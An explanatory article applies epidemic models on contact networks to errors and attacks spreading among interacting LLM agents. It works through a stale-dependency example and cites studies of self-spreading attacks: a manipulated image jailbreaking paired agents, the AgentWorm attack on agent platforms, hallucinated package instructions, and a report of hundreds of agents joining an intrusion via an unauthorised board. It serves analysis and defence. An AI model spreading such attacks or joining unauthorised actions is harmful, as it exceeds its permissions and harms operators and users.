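# Epidemic models on contact networks and how far failures spread among interacting AI agents

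## What does it mean for a failure to spread between agents like an infection?

Epidemic models describe mathematically how an infection spreads through a population. They sort people into a few states, such as susceptible and infected, and set rules for moving between them. Epidemiologists worked out the standard versions in the 1920s, and from the 1960s other researchers applied the same idea to rumours. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are large language models (LLMs) that run in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. Agents that work together exchange messages, files and stored notes, so one agent's mistake can become another's starting point. Researchers use the models to try to predict how many agents will end up with the mistake, and how quickly.

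In the simplest models, every agent can meet every other agent, while in network models each agent can meet only its own contacts. The two can give very different predictions for the same failure, but they use the same terms, most of which can be illustrated with one small example.

### One wrong version number, seven agents

Software projects reuse packages that other people wrote, called dependencies. Coding agents now choose these packages and their versions without asking anyone, and they often choose an old version. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two coding agents 60 programming tasks, three times each, and compared the versions they declared with the latest releases. The agent running Claude Opus 5.5 declared a stale version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%), and the one running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%). The models mostly supplied versions from their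 training data, which doesn't include later releases. Twice, DeepSeek looked up the version in an index that was itself out of date.

Those were agents working alone. Now imagine a team of seven that builds a data-analysis tool. The planner writes in the project plan that the latest release of pandas, a common Python package for handling tables, is version 2. This is false: the latest release that Sharma and colleagues list is 3.0.6. One possible run goes like this:

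| Agent | Receives the claim from | What it then does | Agents it infects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | nobody (recalls it) | writes it into the plan | coder, documentation writer |
| Coder | planner | restricts the project to pandas below version 3 | release agent |
| Documentation writer | planner | writes installation instructions for version 2 | support agent |
| Tester | planner | checks the registry and uses version 3 | none |
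| Reviewer | coder | tells the coder that the restriction is out of date | none |
| Release agent | coder | builds the product with version 2 | none |
| Support agent | documentation writer | tells customers to install version 2 | none |

The contact network shows which agents can pass something to which others. Its nodes are the agents, and its links are the channels they can use. An agent's degree is its number of contacts. Here, the planner can pass things to three agents, the coder to two and the documentation writer to one. Some links run only one way. For example, the support agent reads the documentation, but the documentation writer never sees the support agent's replies.

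*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how errors cascade through teams of agents, draws this map from logs. It links one agent to another when the first agent's output appears in the second agent's context, the text a model receives as input. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) keeps two maps, one of the paths that information could take with the available tools and one of the paths it did take. A shared folder belongs on the first map as soon as two agents can open it, but on the second only once one of them has read what the other left there.

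### Receiving, adopting and passing on

All six of the planner's colleagues received the claim, so they were all exposed to the error. Four of them adopted it by building on the claim, while the tester and the reviewer were only exposed. An agent is infected if it has adopted the error and can pass it on.

Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output meets either of two tests. The first is that the output states or logically implies the claim. In their example, an agent writes "the dependency is pandas-v2". The second is that the output would no longer hold if the claim were removed from the agent's context. The release agent meets the second test because it builds the product on the wrong version, even if it never writes a sentence about pandas. The reviewer repeats the claim in order to reject it, and Xie and colleagues don't count such mentions.

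Exposure can be much more common than adoption. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Eriksen, traces react-codeshift, a package name that a language model made up by combining the names of two real packages. In October 2025 the name entered a public code repository in a batch of 47 model-written "skills", which are instruction files that agents load and follow. By January 2026, 237 repositories contained the instruction to run it, though people did most of the copying, since nearly all were direct forks of the original. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could and tracked its downloads. After a first-day burst from mirrors and security scanners, there were still one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen takes to be agents following the instruction. The evidence is a download count reported on a security company's blog, and it doesn't show who was downloading.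 If Eriksen's inference is right, hundreds of repositories exposed agents to the instruction, but only a few agents acted on it. The same gap may have existed in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to reports cited by Wu and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

An agent that adopts a claim does not always pass it on. The release agent and the support agent both adopted the claim, but neither has another agent downstream to pass it to. An agent that forwards a file unread exposes others without adopting anything, and it is simpler to treat such an agent as part of the channel than as infected.

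Transmission covers the whole step from an infected agent to a contact that adopts. The transmission rate is how fast an infected agent infects one given contact, and the recovery rate is how fast an infected agent stops being infectious. Transmissibility, the probability that an infected agent infects a given contact before recovering, depends on both rates. In this run, the coder recovers by lifting the restriction when the reviewer's note arrives, but the release agent has already built the product, so the recovery comes too late to prevent transmission.

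### The standard models as sequences of states

The shortest sequence is SI, in which a susceptible agent becomes infected and stays infected. An instruction stored in an agent's long-term memory behaves this way if nobody inspects the memory, because the agent loads it again in every session. If each exposure has some chance of infecting, the infection eventually infects every agent that the links can reach, so an SI model is useful only for estimating how long that takes. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 1,000 agents under a similar rule, where an agent that has shared a post remains a sharer permanently. But agents that haven't shared decide again as more of their neighbours share, which allows for complex contagion, where adoption needs reinforcement from several contacts.

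In the SIS model, an infected agent becomes susceptible again as soon as it recovers. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-spreading attacks on agents, uses this model because people or automatic tools clean infected agents from time to time, and a cleaned agent can be reinfected. SIS is the right model for a stored instruction when the operator wipes the agent's memory but leaves the file the instruction came from. Because an SIS infection can circulate indefinitely, the share of agents infected at a given moment is often more informative than the share ever infected.

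SIR adds immunity. A recovered agent neither infects others nor catches the infection again. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) includes an SIR version in which an infected agent infects each susceptible neighbour with probability 0.45 per step and recovers with probability 0.1 per step, so it stays infectious for ten steps on average. (The extremist agents that start the spread never recover.) SIR suits a one-off mistake in a pipeline, where each agent handles a job once and hands over its output. Here "recovered" means only that the agent has finished its job. The release agent corrected nothing and its faulty build still exists, but the agent will neither pass on nor take up this particular mistake again. With no new susceptible agents coming in, such an outbreak always dies out, and the remaining question is how many agents it infects before then.

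None of the three covers the tester, which received the claim and rejected it. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) uses four states to describe where each agent stands on a single false claim: susceptible, exposed, infectious and corrected. An exposed agent has received the claim but has not asserted it or sent it on. A corrected agent has explicitly rejected the claim and still has the evidence in its context. An exposed agent can move directly to corrected, as the tester did. A corrected agent becomes susceptible again when the evidence drops out of its context.

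This last sequence best fits the pandas claim, and more generally any false claim that can return after someone corrects it. The coder is safe while the reviewer's note is in its context, but becomes susceptible again if it starts a new session and reads the old plan without the note. If the correction lasts for the rest of the project, the model behaves like SIR. If it never lasts beyond the moment it is made, the corrected state is unnecessary and SIS is enough.

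E and R can mean different things in agent models than in disease models. In disease models, "exposed" (E) usually means that a person has caught the infection but is not yet infectious, so everyone in that state goes on to become infectious, but an exposed agent may never adopt. R does not always stand for immunity. Wu and colleagues also use S, E, I and R, but their R includes agents that an operator has quarantined or reset. Being in R gives no lasting protection, and a reset agent can go back to S.

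### Counting infections

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infected agent causes while nearly all the others are still susceptible. (The recovered state is also written R, but the two are unrelated.) In the run above, the planner infected two agents, so that run's count is 2.

Averaging over every infected agent in the table gives a misleading result. The five infected agents caused 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 new infections, four in total, for an average of 0.8. Any outbreak that starts from a single agent will average below one, because every infected agent except the first was infected by exactly one other. Even an outbreak that infected a thousand agents would average 0.999. The definition therefore requires nearly all other agents to be susceptible. Agents infected late in an outbreak have few others left to infect, so including them hides how fast it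 grew at the start.

A better way to estimate R is to replay the start many times. Suppose the operator runs the project ten times with the same false claim in the plan, and the planner directly infects 2, 1, 0, 3, 1, 2, 1, 0, 2 and 1 agents. The sum is 13, so the estimate is 1.3, even though the planner infected no one in two of the runs. This estimate applies only to the planner, which has more contacts than any other agent in the team. An estimate for the whole team would have to start from the sort of agent that typically becomes infected. Roughly, an infection can grow if each infected agent infects more than one other on average (R above one), and it dies out if R is below one. R doesn't measure speed, because it counts infections per infected agent, not per hour.

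Niu and colleagues made a count of this kind with real models. They arranged six copies of grok-4.3 in a ring, so that each had two neighbours, planted a false answer in one and recorded how many neighbours adopted it. The average over 36 tasks was 0.667, with 24 adoptions from 72 exposures, or one in three. This rate is a poor measure of the model's gullibility because the set-up determined it. The experimenters displayed a reliability score for every source, and in all 420 decisions the model followed the scores, adopting a neighbour's answer only when the neighbour's score was higher than that of its own source. That was true for two of the six scores they assigned. The counting method is still sound, and it shows why an adoption rate is not a reproduction number, because the same rate would have produced a different average if each agent had had more or fewer neighbours.

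Reach is the number or share of agents ever infected from a given start. Epidemiologists call it the final size. In the pandas run, the reach is five of seven agents, or 71%, including the coder, which later recovered. Some authors leave out the first agent, which would make the reach four of six. Niu and colleagues count this way, and in the 12 tasks they followed on the ring until the spread stopped, the false answer spread to an average of one of the five other agents.

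### Where the analogy is loose

Wu and colleagues take the agent in one particular session as their unit because an operator can delete an agent's session and start a clean one, which is impossible with a patient. The same model can be infected in one session and clean in another at the same time, because the error is in the context and does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The population in an agent epidemic is therefore a population of sessions, and its size changes whenever the operator starts or stops some. A reset offers only limited protection, because if the plan still names version 2, the fresh coder reads it at the start of its first task.

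Epidemic models usually treat the tenth infection as identical to the first, but agents summarise and paraphrase the messages they pass on. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that content carried in memory degrades with every hop for this reason. The made-up package name react-codeshift survived better. Among the copies Eriksen found, someone had translated the instructions into Japanese and someone else had swapped the command that runs the package, but the name was unchanged. Short exact strings such as names and version numbers probably survive retelling more easily than long instructions do. A claim can also become more infectious, for example if a summary shortens "probably version 2" to "version 2". A constant transmission rate is therefore an approximation.

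There is no direct test for whether a false claim has infected an agent, so researchers have to judge from its messages, files and actions. Their criteria differ, so a reach of 60% would mean something different in each of these three studies. Niu and colleagues assign an agent's state from what it visibly did with the claim. *Mind Viruses* (2026) uses a language model to read an agent's files and decide whether they contain enough self-propagating content. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* counts an agent as infected once the narrative has reached it, which by the stricter definition is only exposure.

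The hardest case to judge is a mistake that agents make independently but that looks contagious. Ten of the tasks that Sharma and colleagues set concerned GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated build steps, and both agents declared an old version in all 30 of their runs on these tasks. If seven such agents worked in a team, all seven would probably make the mistake without any message passing between them, and the log would resemble an outbreak that reached every agent. Wu and colleagues raise the same doubt about why agents gathered on one message board, since common inputs or independent discovery could explain it as well as contact could. A simple check for the pandas claim is to run the project again with the link from planner to coder cut. If the coder still chooses version 2 about as often, the planner did not infect it.

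## What do the models predict when any agent can meet any other?

In the team of seven, the planner could pass its mistake to only three colleagues. The simplest epidemic models ignore such limits and assume homogeneous mixing, meaning that any agent is equally likely to meet any other at any moment. Their predictions depend only on the number of agents, how many contacts each has at a time, and the transmission and recovery rates.

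### The equations

Suppose each agent has k contacts at a time and keeps exchanging them for new ones, picked at random from all N agents. Let i be the share of agents that are infected. In the SIS model, where a recovered agent can catch the failure again, everyone else is susceptible, a share of 1 − i. An infected agent infects each susceptible contact at rate β. On average k(1 − i) of its contacts are susceptible, so it causes kβ(1 − i) new infections per unit of time. Multiplying by i gives the new infections in the whole population, and subtracting the recoveries, γi, gives the rate at which the infected share changes:

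di/dt = kβi(1 − i) − γi

In the SIR model, recovered agents are immune, so the susceptible share shrinks as the outbreak goes on and needs its own letter, x:

dx/dt = −kβxi

di/dt = kβxi − γi

Pereira (2025), in *Epidemics models in Networks*, derives both models step by step, but uses β for the product written here as kβ. When any agent can meet any other, only this product matters, so ten contacts at a transmission rate of 0.1 have the same effect as one contact at a rate of 1.

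An infected agent stays infectious for 1/γ on average. While nearly all other agents are susceptible, it infects kβ of them per unit of time, so the reproduction number is R = kβ/γ.

Transmissibility, the chance of infecting a given contact before recovery, doesn't appear in this formula. In a large mixed population an infected agent almost never makes infectious contact with the same agent twice, as *Real-time growth rate for general stochastic SIR epidemics on unclustered networks* (2015) notes, so almost none of its transmissions go to agents it has already infected. With fixed contacts some do, and R needs a correction. If an infection never ends, as with an instruction in a memory that nobody inspects, γ is zero and R is infinite under mixing, whereas on a network R can't exceed the number of contacts.

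### Growth, plateau and final reach

If k = 4, β = 0.04 per hour and γ = 0.1 per hour, an infected agent stays infectious for ten hours on average, β/γ is 0.4, and R is 1.6.

At the start almost every agent is susceptible, so both models reduce to di/dt = (kβ − γ)i. The solution is exponential growth, i(t) = i(0)e^((kβ − γ)t). Here the growth rate is 0.16 − 0.1 = 0.06 per hour, so the number of infected agents doubles about every 12 hours. If kβ were below γ, meaning R was below one, the number would shrink exponentially.

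Because infections grow exponentially, the time to saturation increases only with the logarithm of the population size, N. Every tenfold increase in N adds ln(10)/0.06, or about 38 hours. Starting from one infected agent, the SIS infection reaches half its eventual level in about 99 hours among 1,000 agents and in about 214 hours among a million.

Growth slows as infected agents meet more agents that are already infected. In the SIS model, the infected share i levels off at 1 − 1/R, where new infections equal recoveries: kβ(1 − i) = γ. For R = 1.6 the plateau is 37.5%. The other 62.5% of an infected agent's contacts are susceptible, so each infected agent causes 1.6 × 0.625 = 1 new infection on average before it recovers. Individual agents keep recovering and getting reinfected, but the infected share stays roughly the same.

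For an SIR outbreak, the figure to predict is the reach. Miller (2016), in *Mathematical models of SIR disease spread with combined non-sexual and sexual transmission*, gives a short way to calculate it. Let S be the reach as a share of all agents (S has nothing to do with the susceptible state here). Each of the SN agents that become infected transmits R times on average, to agents picked at random. That makes RSN transmissions shared among N agents, or RS per agent. When random events average RS per agent, the chance that an agent receives none is e^(−RS). The agents that receive none are the ones that escape infection, so 1 − S = e^(−RS), or

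S = 1 − exp(−RS)

No simple formula gives S, but repeated substitution finds it. With R = 1.6 and a first guess of 0.5, the right-hand side gives 0.55. Substituting 0.55 gives 0.59, the next step gives 0.61, and the values settle at 0.64, so the failure eventually infects about 64% of the agents. The relation assumes that only a very small fraction of agents is infected at the start. If 5% are, the reach rises to 68%.

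The reach is well above the 37.5% at which growth stops, because many agents are still infectious at that point. Each infected agent then causes fewer than one new infection, but transmission continues while the outbreak declines. Pereira also derives the largest share of agents infected at once, 1 − (1 + ln R)/R. For R = 1.6, an operator who checked at the peak would find only about 8% of agents infected, although nearly two in three catch the failure at some point.

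| R | SIS: infected at the plateau | SIR: infected at the peak | SIR: ever infected | Doubling time at the start, in average infectious periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.4% | 18% | 6.9 |
| 1.6 | 38% | 8% | 64% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 80% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 67% | 30% | 94% | 0.3 |

These predictions are for large populations. In Miller's simulations, runs with 1,000 individuals scatter around the curve, while a run with 100,000 lies almost exactly on it. Chance matters much more in a small team or at the start of any outbreak, so a failure with R above one can still die out after infecting a handful of agents.

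### A million randomly paired agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested a population of agents that mixed at random. The agents ran LLaVA-1.5, an open model, now several generations old, that takes text and images. In every round, a program randomly split the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them for a short chat. The infection was a manipulated image that led agents to produce a chosen harmful sentence. It could pass only from questioner to answerer.

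Their equation is the SIS equation with one extra factor. Let c be the share of agents carrying the image, β the probability that a carrying questioner infects a clean answerer, and γ the probability that a carrier recovers in a given round. The change in c over one round is then

βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The 2 is there because a carrier is the questioner in only half its rounds. In the notation used above, k is one half and R is β/(2γ). Gu and colleagues find that the infection spreads only if β is greater than 2γ, and that the infected share levels off at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, R is 4 and the infected share levels off at 75%. Their model treats carrying the image and acting on it separately, so if 95% of carriers produce the harmful sentence in a given round, the share of all agents doing so levels off at 71%. Simulations of these rules with 16,384 agents matched the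 theoretical curves.

They then ran the chats with the actual model. With one initial carrier among 256 agents, 90% had produced the harmful sentence at least once after about 15 to 17 rounds. An agent recovers when newer images push the manipulated one out of its limited memory, so a smaller memory means a higher γ. As the equation suggests, cutting the memory from ten images to two lowered the share of agents producing the sentence in round 16, from 78–90% to 44–56% depending on the version of the image.

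In the best-known run, almost all of a million agents became infected within 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's experimental section says that the image started in 1,024 agents to save computation, although a figure caption describes a single starting agent. Under the formula that Gu and colleagues derive, starting from one agent would take about 14 more rounds. The formula treats time as continuous. Counting in whole rounds raises the figure to about 17, because the number of carriers can grow by at most half per round on average. Gu and colleagues also used the formula, without running the case, to claim that a billion agents would take only about 14 rounds more than a million.

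The chats and infections in these runs were real model outputs, but a program paired the agents at random by design. The experiment therefore confirms that the equations describe randomly paired agents. It provides no evidence that deployed agents meet at random.

### Forty thousand agents on paper

*AgentWorm*, the 2026 study of self-spreading attacks, targets OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents with more than 40,000 active instances, according to the project's own telemetry. The researchers tested the attack on a few isolated instances and then used the same kind of equation to calculate what would happen to all 40,000.

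| Ingredient | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Success against one agent | 40% to 84%, depending on the model | measured in 2,250 trials |
| Length of infection chains | means of 3.0 to 4.8 hops, by route | measured in 90 chains, stopped at 5 hops |
| Persistence | still present after 5 restarts in 90 of 90 trials | measured |
| Population | 40,000, all running the same model | telemetry for the number; the uniform model is assumed |
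| Contacts | 5 peers per cycle, any agent with any other | assumed |
| Recovery | 0.05 or 0.50 per cycle | assumed |
| R and plateau | see below | calculated |

Multiplying five peers by the success rate gives 2.0 new infections per infected agent per cycle for the most resistant model and 4.2 for the most compliant. The paper's graphs label these numbers R₀, the usual symbol for the reproduction number, but they count infections in one cycle rather than over the whole time an agent is infectious. The text also gives an R for the whole infectious period, calculated by converting the per-cycle numbers into continuous rates. With a recovery rate of 0.05 per cycle, this R is 21 to 32.

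Multiplying 2.0 infections per cycle by an average of 20 infectious cycles gives 40 instead of 21. The difference comes from the conversion and hardly matters at this level, because the plateau formula gives at least 95% for any R above 20. The paper's plateaus are 95% to 97%, and the most compliant model gets close to its plateau within seven or eight cycles. If operators clean half of all infected agents every cycle (recovery at 0.50), the plateaus fall to between 37% and 58%.

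Errors in the success rate barely affect the plateau under slow cleaning but can greatly change it under fast cleaning. The attacking agent had up to three attempts in each trial, and success on the first attempt ranged from 22% to 62%. If a cycle leaves time for only one attempt per peer, the same formulas give plateaus of 93% to 96% under slow cleaning, almost unchanged, and 7% to 51% under fast cleaning. For the most resistant model, R would then be 1.07, barely enough for the infection to persist. *AgentWorm* concludes from the 37–58% range that frequent cleaning can't prevent platform-wide infection. For a resistant model, that conclusion depends on how many attempts fit into a cycle, which the experiments didn't measure.

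The researchers expect slower spread in practice, because real channels carry other messages that compete for an agent's attention, people may notice odd requests and step in, and some operators change the default settings. The assumption that each agent meets five new peers per cycle, drawn from anywhere on the platform, is at least as uncertain. Such contacts would soon carry an infection out of any group chat, whereas agents that mostly meet the same few peers would run out of new ones to infect. Wu and colleagues point out that, in general, R can't be inferred from the harm measured in a one-step test. Repeated contacts and shared causes of failure move the threshold, so R has to be estimated for each deployment. The trials are good evidence that one agent can infect another and that chains of several hops occur, but the 95% prediction depends mainly on the assumption about contacts,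 which nobody has tested.

### Why modellers assume mixing

Assuming that any agent can meet any other is convenient because it requires no map of contacts, which outsiders rarely have for a deployed system. The equations are also easy to solve and have been studied for decades. Le and Onnela (2024) write in *Connecting Mass-action Models and Network Models for Infectious Diseases* that such models have accurately predicted the spread of several diseases, especially influenza.

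Pereira works through a favourable case, an influenza outbreak in 1978 at an English boarding school with 763 boys, of whom 19 escaped infection. Solving the final-size relation for R gives 3.8, which implies a peak of 293 infected boys. The highest daily count was 296. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because the calculation used the final outcome. An estimate from the early growth alone gave an R of 3.2 and a peak of 247. The counts also recorded boys who were ill, and illness lasted about five days, while the boys were infectious for only about two. Still, boys who share a school for weeks come close to meeting at random, and one equation with two rates described the outbreak fairly well.

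Agents come close to meeting at random if a scheduler hands each job to whichever agent is free, or if they change partners many times while infected. *SIR epidemics in dynamic contact networks* (2007) describes a model that reproduces both the mixing model and the fixed network by adjusting the rate of partner exchange. The agents should also be similar in how many contacts they have and how easily they adopt the failure. The team that built the data-analysis tool meets none of these conditions, since its seven agents have fixed roles and channels.

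Even agents that move freely may not mix well enough for these models. Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, simulated crowds of agents that see and hear their neighbours and update their emotional state. Durupinar let the agents move freely for the comparison with epidemic models, because those models assume mixing. SIS fitted the share of alarmed agents better than SIR did, with an error of 0.076 against 0.128, but no single pair of rates fitted both phases of the spread. Alarm spread outwards from the first alarmed agents in a wave, which a mixing model can't produce because it doesn't include distance.

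Spreading can be uneven even when any agent can meet any other, so unevenness is weaker evidence against mixing than it seems. In the simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 43% of the agents that caught the infection early passed it to nobody, and the 20% that infected the most others caused 62% of the infections. A mixing model with identical agents and an R of 1.3 predicts almost exactly these two figures, because some agents happen to recover quickly and others stay infectious for a long time. But the three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and in that model only about one infected agent in 50,000 would infect 19 or more. Some agents in the simulations were probably better placed to spread the infection than others.

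When the contacts are unknown, a mixing model can still serve as a pessimistic estimate. It is equivalent to a network that links every agent to every other, and Le and Onnela prove that in large populations its early reproduction number is an upper bound on that of any network. The proof relies on their transmission rule, under which an agent with a hundred contacts infects others hardly faster in total than an agent with five. That rule may suit an agent that handles one conversation at a time, but not one that sends every message to all its contacts at once. If a few agents of the second kind have very many contacts, a mixing model based on the average number of contacts can underestimate the spread.

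## What changes when each agent has only a few fixed contacts?

Under mixing, an infected agent keeps swapping its contacts for new ones, nearly all of them susceptible. In many agent teams, though, contacts stay the same. A coder, for example, may report to the same reviewer for the whole project. Keeling and Eames (2005) point out in *Networks and epidemic models* that an individual can have the same number of contacts per unit of time in both kinds of model, but a network keeps the set of contacts fixed. This change alone can reverse a prediction. With the rates of the earlier example (k = 4, β = 0.04 and γ = 0.1 per hour), mixing predicts that an SIR failure can spread to 64% of a large system, but on a random network with fixed contacts it dies out after reaching nine agents on average.

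### Why fixed contacts slow the spread

In the mixing example, each infected agent caused 1.6 new infections, which is four contacts times β/γ = 0.4 transmissions per contact. When contacts are fixed, some of those transmissions don't cause new infections.

Every infected agent except the first caught the failure from one of its own contacts, and passing it back achieves nothing. If the coder took the wrong pandas version from the planner, telling the planner about version 2 infects nobody new. Keeling and Grenfell (2000), in *Individual-based Perspectives on R0*, put this as a rule: the first infected individual can infect its whole neighbourhood, and each later one can infect at most one fewer. With three useful contacts instead of four, R drops from 1.6 to 1.2. (If links run only one way, the source usually isn't among the agents that the infected agent can send to, and this loss disappears.)

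An infected agent also runs out of contacts to infect. The average of 0.4 includes repeats, because an agent that stays infectious for a long time may send the same contact the same false claim three times. Only the first successful transmission infects the contact, as *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* notes. The chance of at least one transmission over a given link is 0.29, so R falls again, from 1.2 to 0.86. Infections tend to happen early, while the agent still has susceptible contacts. On average, they happen about 7 hours after the agent caught the failure, compared with 10 hours under mixing.

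Clustering among infected agents can reduce spread further. Suppose the coder and the documentation writer both catch the claim from the planner and send drafts to the same editor. They have two links to the editor but can infect it only once between them. Keeling and Grenfell find that this effect is weak on networks with mostly long-range links and strong on grids and other networks of local links. Its size depends on how the whole network is connected, so it can't be calculated from k, β and γ alone.

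### Transmissibility and the cap on R

The simplest network to analyse is a random one in which every agent has the same number of contacts, k. It is built by giving each agent k link ends and joining all the ends in pairs at random. When such a network is large, two branches of a small outbreak almost never meet, so the outbreak spreads like a tree and clustering can be ignored.

Consider one link between an infected agent and a susceptible contact. Either the failure crosses the link, which happens at rate β, or the infected agent recovers first, at rate γ. The chance that transmission wins this race is the transmissibility:

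T = β/(β + γ)

For β = 0.04 and γ = 0.1, T is 0.04/0.14, or 2/7. Newman's *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* shows that this approach also works when transmission probabilities vary independently from link to link. The failure then spreads as if every link had the average probability.

An infected agent other than the first has k − 1 contacts left to infect, each with probability T, so

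R = T(k − 1)

In the example, R is 3 × 2/7, or 0.86. T is a probability and can't exceed one, so R can't exceed k − 1, however infectious the failure is. With four contacts, the limit is three. Under mixing, R = kβ/γ has no upper limit, because an infected agent never runs out of new contacts.

The speed of spread follows from counting live links, meaning links that join an infected agent to a susceptible one. A live link disappears at rate γ because its infected end recovers. At rate β the failure crosses it, which uses up that link but creates k − 1 new ones around the newly infected agent, a net gain of k − 2. The number of live links, and with it the outbreak, therefore grows at the rate

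β(k − 2) − γ

which is also the early growth rate that *Networks and the Epidemiology of Infectious Disease*, a review of network models, gives for a network of equal degree. In the example the rate is 0.08 − 0.1 = −0.02 per hour. Mixing predicted that the number of infected agents would double about every 12 hours, but on the network it halves about every 35.

An outbreak grows only if β/γ is above 1/(k − 2), compared with 1/k under mixing:

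| Contacts per agent (k) | Threshold in β/γ, mixing | Threshold in β/γ, random network | Cap on R, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 49 |

When β/γ is between the two thresholds, the failure spreads in the mixing model but dies out in the network model. For k = 4, a ratio of 0.4 falls in this range. With 50 contacts per agent, the two thresholds are nearly equal. Above both thresholds, the failure spreads in both models, but faster in the mixing model. If β and γ are both 0.1 per hour and k is 4, the outbreak grows at 0.3 per hour in the mixing model and 0.1 per hour in the network model.

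Local links raise the threshold further. In simulations of SIR on a large square grid, where every agent also has four contacts, the threshold is a β/γ of about 1.17, more than twice the value on the random network. At that threshold, T(k − 1) is about 1.6, so on a grid the formula can give an R well above one for a failure that can barely spread.

With two contacts each, agents form a ring or a chain, the cap is one, and every outbreak stays small unless transmission is certain.

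### Nine agents or 64%

When R is below one, the average size of an outbreak has a simple formula. The first agent infects kT others on average. Each of those infects R = (k − 1)T more, each of which infects R more, and so on. Adding up the generations gives

1 + kT(1 + R + R² + …) = 1 + kT/(1 − (k − 1)T)

With k = 4 and T = 2/7, kT is 8/7 and 1 − (k − 1)T is 1/7, so the average is 1 + 8 = 9 agents, including the first. Newman derives a more general formula that allows agents to have different numbers of contacts. The derivation assumes that transmissions over different links are independent, which isn't quite true here because all of an agent's links share its infectious period. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* finds that the threshold and the average outbreak size below it are still correct.

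Outbreak sizes vary widely around the average of nine. In 38% of outbreaks, the first agent recovers before infecting anyone, while a few outbreaks reach dozens of agents. The average is the same for any large system, so it is about 1% of a thousand agents and a negligible share of a million.

The mixing figure of 64% covers only outbreaks that take off, and with R = 1.6 only 37.5% of those that begin with a single agent do. When failed starts are included, mixing predicts an average reach of about 24%. The fair comparison is therefore about 240 against 9 for a thousand agents, and about 240,000 against 9 for a million.

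The average outbreak size of nine depends on the assumption of a constant recovery rate. Under that assumption, some agents recover almost at once while others stay infectious for a very long time, much of it spent on contacts they have already infected. Keeling and Grenfell also work out the case in which everyone is infectious for the same length of time, where T becomes 1 − e^(−β/γ). If every agent in the example stayed infectious for exactly ten hours, perhaps because a scheduler restarts it then, T would rise from 0.29 to 0.33 and R from 0.86 to 0.99, while the mixing R would stay at 1.6. The average outbreak on a very large network would grow from nine agents to about 121. Close to the threshold, a precise prediction of outbreak size is therefore unreliable unless the operator knows how infectious periods vary.

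Niu and colleagues' ring of six agents allows a rough check of the formula. With k = 2 and T set to their adoption rate of one in three, the formula gives an average outbreak of two agents, including the first. This matches their result, in which the false answer spread to one other agent on average. But the test is small, and the displayed reliability scores determined which agents adopted the answer, so the match may be partly luck.

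### Reinfection and the pair approximation

These formulas don't apply directly to SIS, because the agent that passed on a failure may recover and then catch it again over the same link from the agent it infected.

The usual method is a pair approximation, which tracks linked pairs of agents as well as single agents. Keeling (1999), in *The effects of local spatial structure on epidemiological invasions*, used equations for the correlations between individuals to study how infections invade a population without running large simulations. Let [I] be the number of infected agents, [S] the number of susceptible ones and [SI] the number of live links. Then

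d[I]/dt = β[SI] − γ[I]

This equation is exact, but it needs [SI], which has an equation of its own:

d[SI]/dt = β([SSI] − [ISI] − [SI]) + γ([II] − [SI])

[SSI] counts the cases in which a susceptible agent has one susceptible and one infected contact. When the middle agent catches the failure, its link to the susceptible contact becomes live. [ISI] counts susceptible agents between two infected contacts, where an infection from one side ends the live link on the other. The remaining β term covers the live link that the failure crosses. Recovery creates a live link when one of two linked infected agents recovers, and removes one when the infected end of a live link does. ([II], [SS] and [ISI] count each case twice, once in each direction.)

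The equation for pairs now depends on triples, the equation for triples would depend on groups of four, and so on up to the whole network. The approximation stops the chain by estimating triples from pairs:

[ABC] ≈ ((k − 1)/k) × [AB][BC]/[B]

Here A, B and C stand for any states. The estimate assumes that once the state of the middle agent is known, the states of its contacts are independent of one another. Since every agent has k contacts, [SI] + [II] = k[I] and [SS] + [SI] = k[S], and the system is complete. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the plateau:

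infected share = 1 − (k − 1)/(k(k − 1)β/γ − 1)

For k = 4 and β/γ = 0.4, the steady-state share of failed agents is 1 − 3/3.8, or 21%, compared with 37.5% under mixing. The threshold is β/γ = 1/(k − 1), or 0.33 here, which is between the mixing value of 0.25 and the SIR value of 0.5. So when β/γ is 0.4, a failure that agents can catch only once dies out on the random network, while one that they can catch again may persist.

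Infected agents also cluster at the plateau in the pair approximation. There, 62.5% of an infected agent's contacts are susceptible, the same as under mixing. But 79% of the whole population is susceptible, compared with 62.5% under mixing. So 37.5% of an infected agent's contacts are infected, almost twice the 21% infected in the population as a whole.

Because the pair approximation uses only the number of contacts, it gives the same result for a random network and a square grid when both have degree four and no triangles. On the grid, two neighbours of an agent often share another neighbour, so infections often reach agents that are already infected. In simulations, the SIS threshold on a large grid is at β/γ of about 0.41. At 0.4, the failure therefore eventually dies out on the grid, although the pair approximation predicts that it will persist in 21% of agents.

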